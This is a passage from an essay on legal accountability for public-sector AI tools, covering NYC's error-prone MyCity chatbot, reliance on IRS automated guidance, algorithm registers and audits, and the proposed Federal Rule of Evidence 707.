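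New York City's MyCity chatbot shows how this can affect many users at once. The city launched it in October 2023 to give business owners information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that, when journalists tested it, the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, shops that they could refuse cash, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. These answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers.

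At a panel that March, a city commissioner had said of the Air Canada case, "That can't happen to government." After the journalists published their findings, the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. An employer who had followed its advice on tips would still have broken the law, and the warning would have made it harder to blame the city.

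The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was sending visitors to its ordinary website. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, so the budget gap seems to have prompted its removal, even though its errors were already known.

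**Tax guidance in the United States.** The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have done the fullest research on such tools. Their *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025) reports on a study of automated guidance across the federal government from 2019 to 2023. Most of the study therefore predates generative chatbots, which agencies had avoided for fear of hallucinated answers.

Suppose an automated tool from the tax agency, the IRS, wrongly tells someone that the cost of an MBA is deductible, and she enrols because of it. She still can't claim the deduction, because the tax code prohibits it. It is less clear whether she also risks a penalty. One post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog, citing Blank and Osofsky, states that taxpayers can't rely on incorrect informal guidance even to avoid penalties. Another post there notes that a taxpayer who acted in good faith and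 with reasonable cause may sometimes have a defence. Both can be true if the guidance doesn't protect her by itself but helps to show that she behaved reasonably. Each taxpayer would then have to argue this individually.

Blank and Osofsky (2023) proposed a clearer rule. Under the rule, users could hold an agency to a statement its tool gives everyone, if they reasonably relied on it. If the answer depends on what a user enters, the user could at least cite that answer as a defence against penalties. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, did not adopt the recommendation on reliance, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*.

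Their distinction makes sense as a matter of proof, because anyone can look up a fixed statement, but a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and partly on chance. When journalists twice asked MyCity a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, in his exact words, they got two answers very different from his. An agency bound by every answer might have to honour the strangest answer from a million conversations, and people could keep asking until they got it. Protection from penalties mostly avoids this problem, because users still pay the tax they owe. It also seems the fairer minimum, since the agency chose to offer the tool and people without an accountant are most likely to depend on it.

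It does not help someone who gets too strict an answer. If a chatbot on the municipality's website tells Parent A that an illness must last a year, she may never apply. Danish authorities have a general duty to guide people about the rules, and she could argue that the municipality should treat her as if she had applied on the day she asked. But she would have to discover the mistake and prove what the chatbot told her, so the municipality should let users save their conversations.

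Agencies could find many such errors by testing their tools with questions whose answers they already know. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Treasury's inspector general was still recommending that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat for tax collection.

### Public registers and independent auditors

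A public register lists the algorithms that authorities use, normally with their purpose and the office responsible. The Dutch government has had one since December 2022. Journalists and lawyers can use a register to learn that a system exists, which is often the hardest fact to find out. But authorities write the entries themselves, and the entries are unlikely to cover a caseworker pasting a file into an ordinary chatbot. Readers also learn little about mistakes from an entry unless it includes the latest audit. An audit result such as "five serious errors in 200 cases, four of them refusals" would be more useful to Parent A than the name of the model.

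Pamuk doubts that technical openness gives citizens much power. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that most people can't understand the details of a model's design, so publishing them mainly empowers AI experts from private companies. These experts become intermediaries who can evaluate or obscure the models without answering to the public. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public understands, including how it distributes benefits and burdens.

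One of Pamuk's examples is a US policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 students and other foreigners reportedly lost their visas, and the students saw no evidence against them. Even if the phrases the tool looked for were published, the public would not know who decided what counts as support, or why losing a visa was a suitable response.

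This objection is strong against audits of a model's parameters but weaker against audits that decide cases again, which ordinary people can understand. Even then, an audit can't settle how much error is acceptable. Auditors might report that 1% of refusals are seriously wrong, but somebody accountable to voters has to decide whether faster decisions justify that.

Auditors also need enough independence to publish bad news. They should have access to complete files, and the department they audit shouldn't choose the sample or control their pay. In one example of outside scrutiny, the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, the city's elected comptroller concluded that the city had managed the wider MyCity programme poorly after spending $100 million on it. That finding is about projects and contracts, so an authority can pass such an audit even if its chatbot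 gives wrong answers.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Proposed Rule 707 is the most prominent attempt in the United States to regulate AI output in court. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert witness's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid this test by offering a program's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same test to that output.

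A benefits agency might sue a parent in federal court and offer as evidence an AI system's conclusion that her bank statements show hidden income. Under the draft that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised in May, the agency would have to warn her in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably reached that conclusion. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, possibly including independent validation tests.

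The Justice Department opposes the rule, predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes other objections, that the original wording could cover routine evidence such as location data and that poorer parties couldn't afford the experts. In the bank statement example the agency would have to pay for the expert, but a parent who wanted to use an AI analysis against the agency would have to pay for one herself.

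The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 not to move it forward for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

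Ontario is moving faster. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the drafting subcommittee, reports that Ontario's civil rules committee has sent proposals to the attorney general. Parties would have to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it and the prompts.

Even if the American judiciary adopted Rule 707, the rule would not cover most decisions that people in Parent A's position receive. It applies to evidence that parties offer at trial, so it would not cover a judge's own research or a caseworker's draft. American benefit hearings also generally do not follow the federal rules of evidence.
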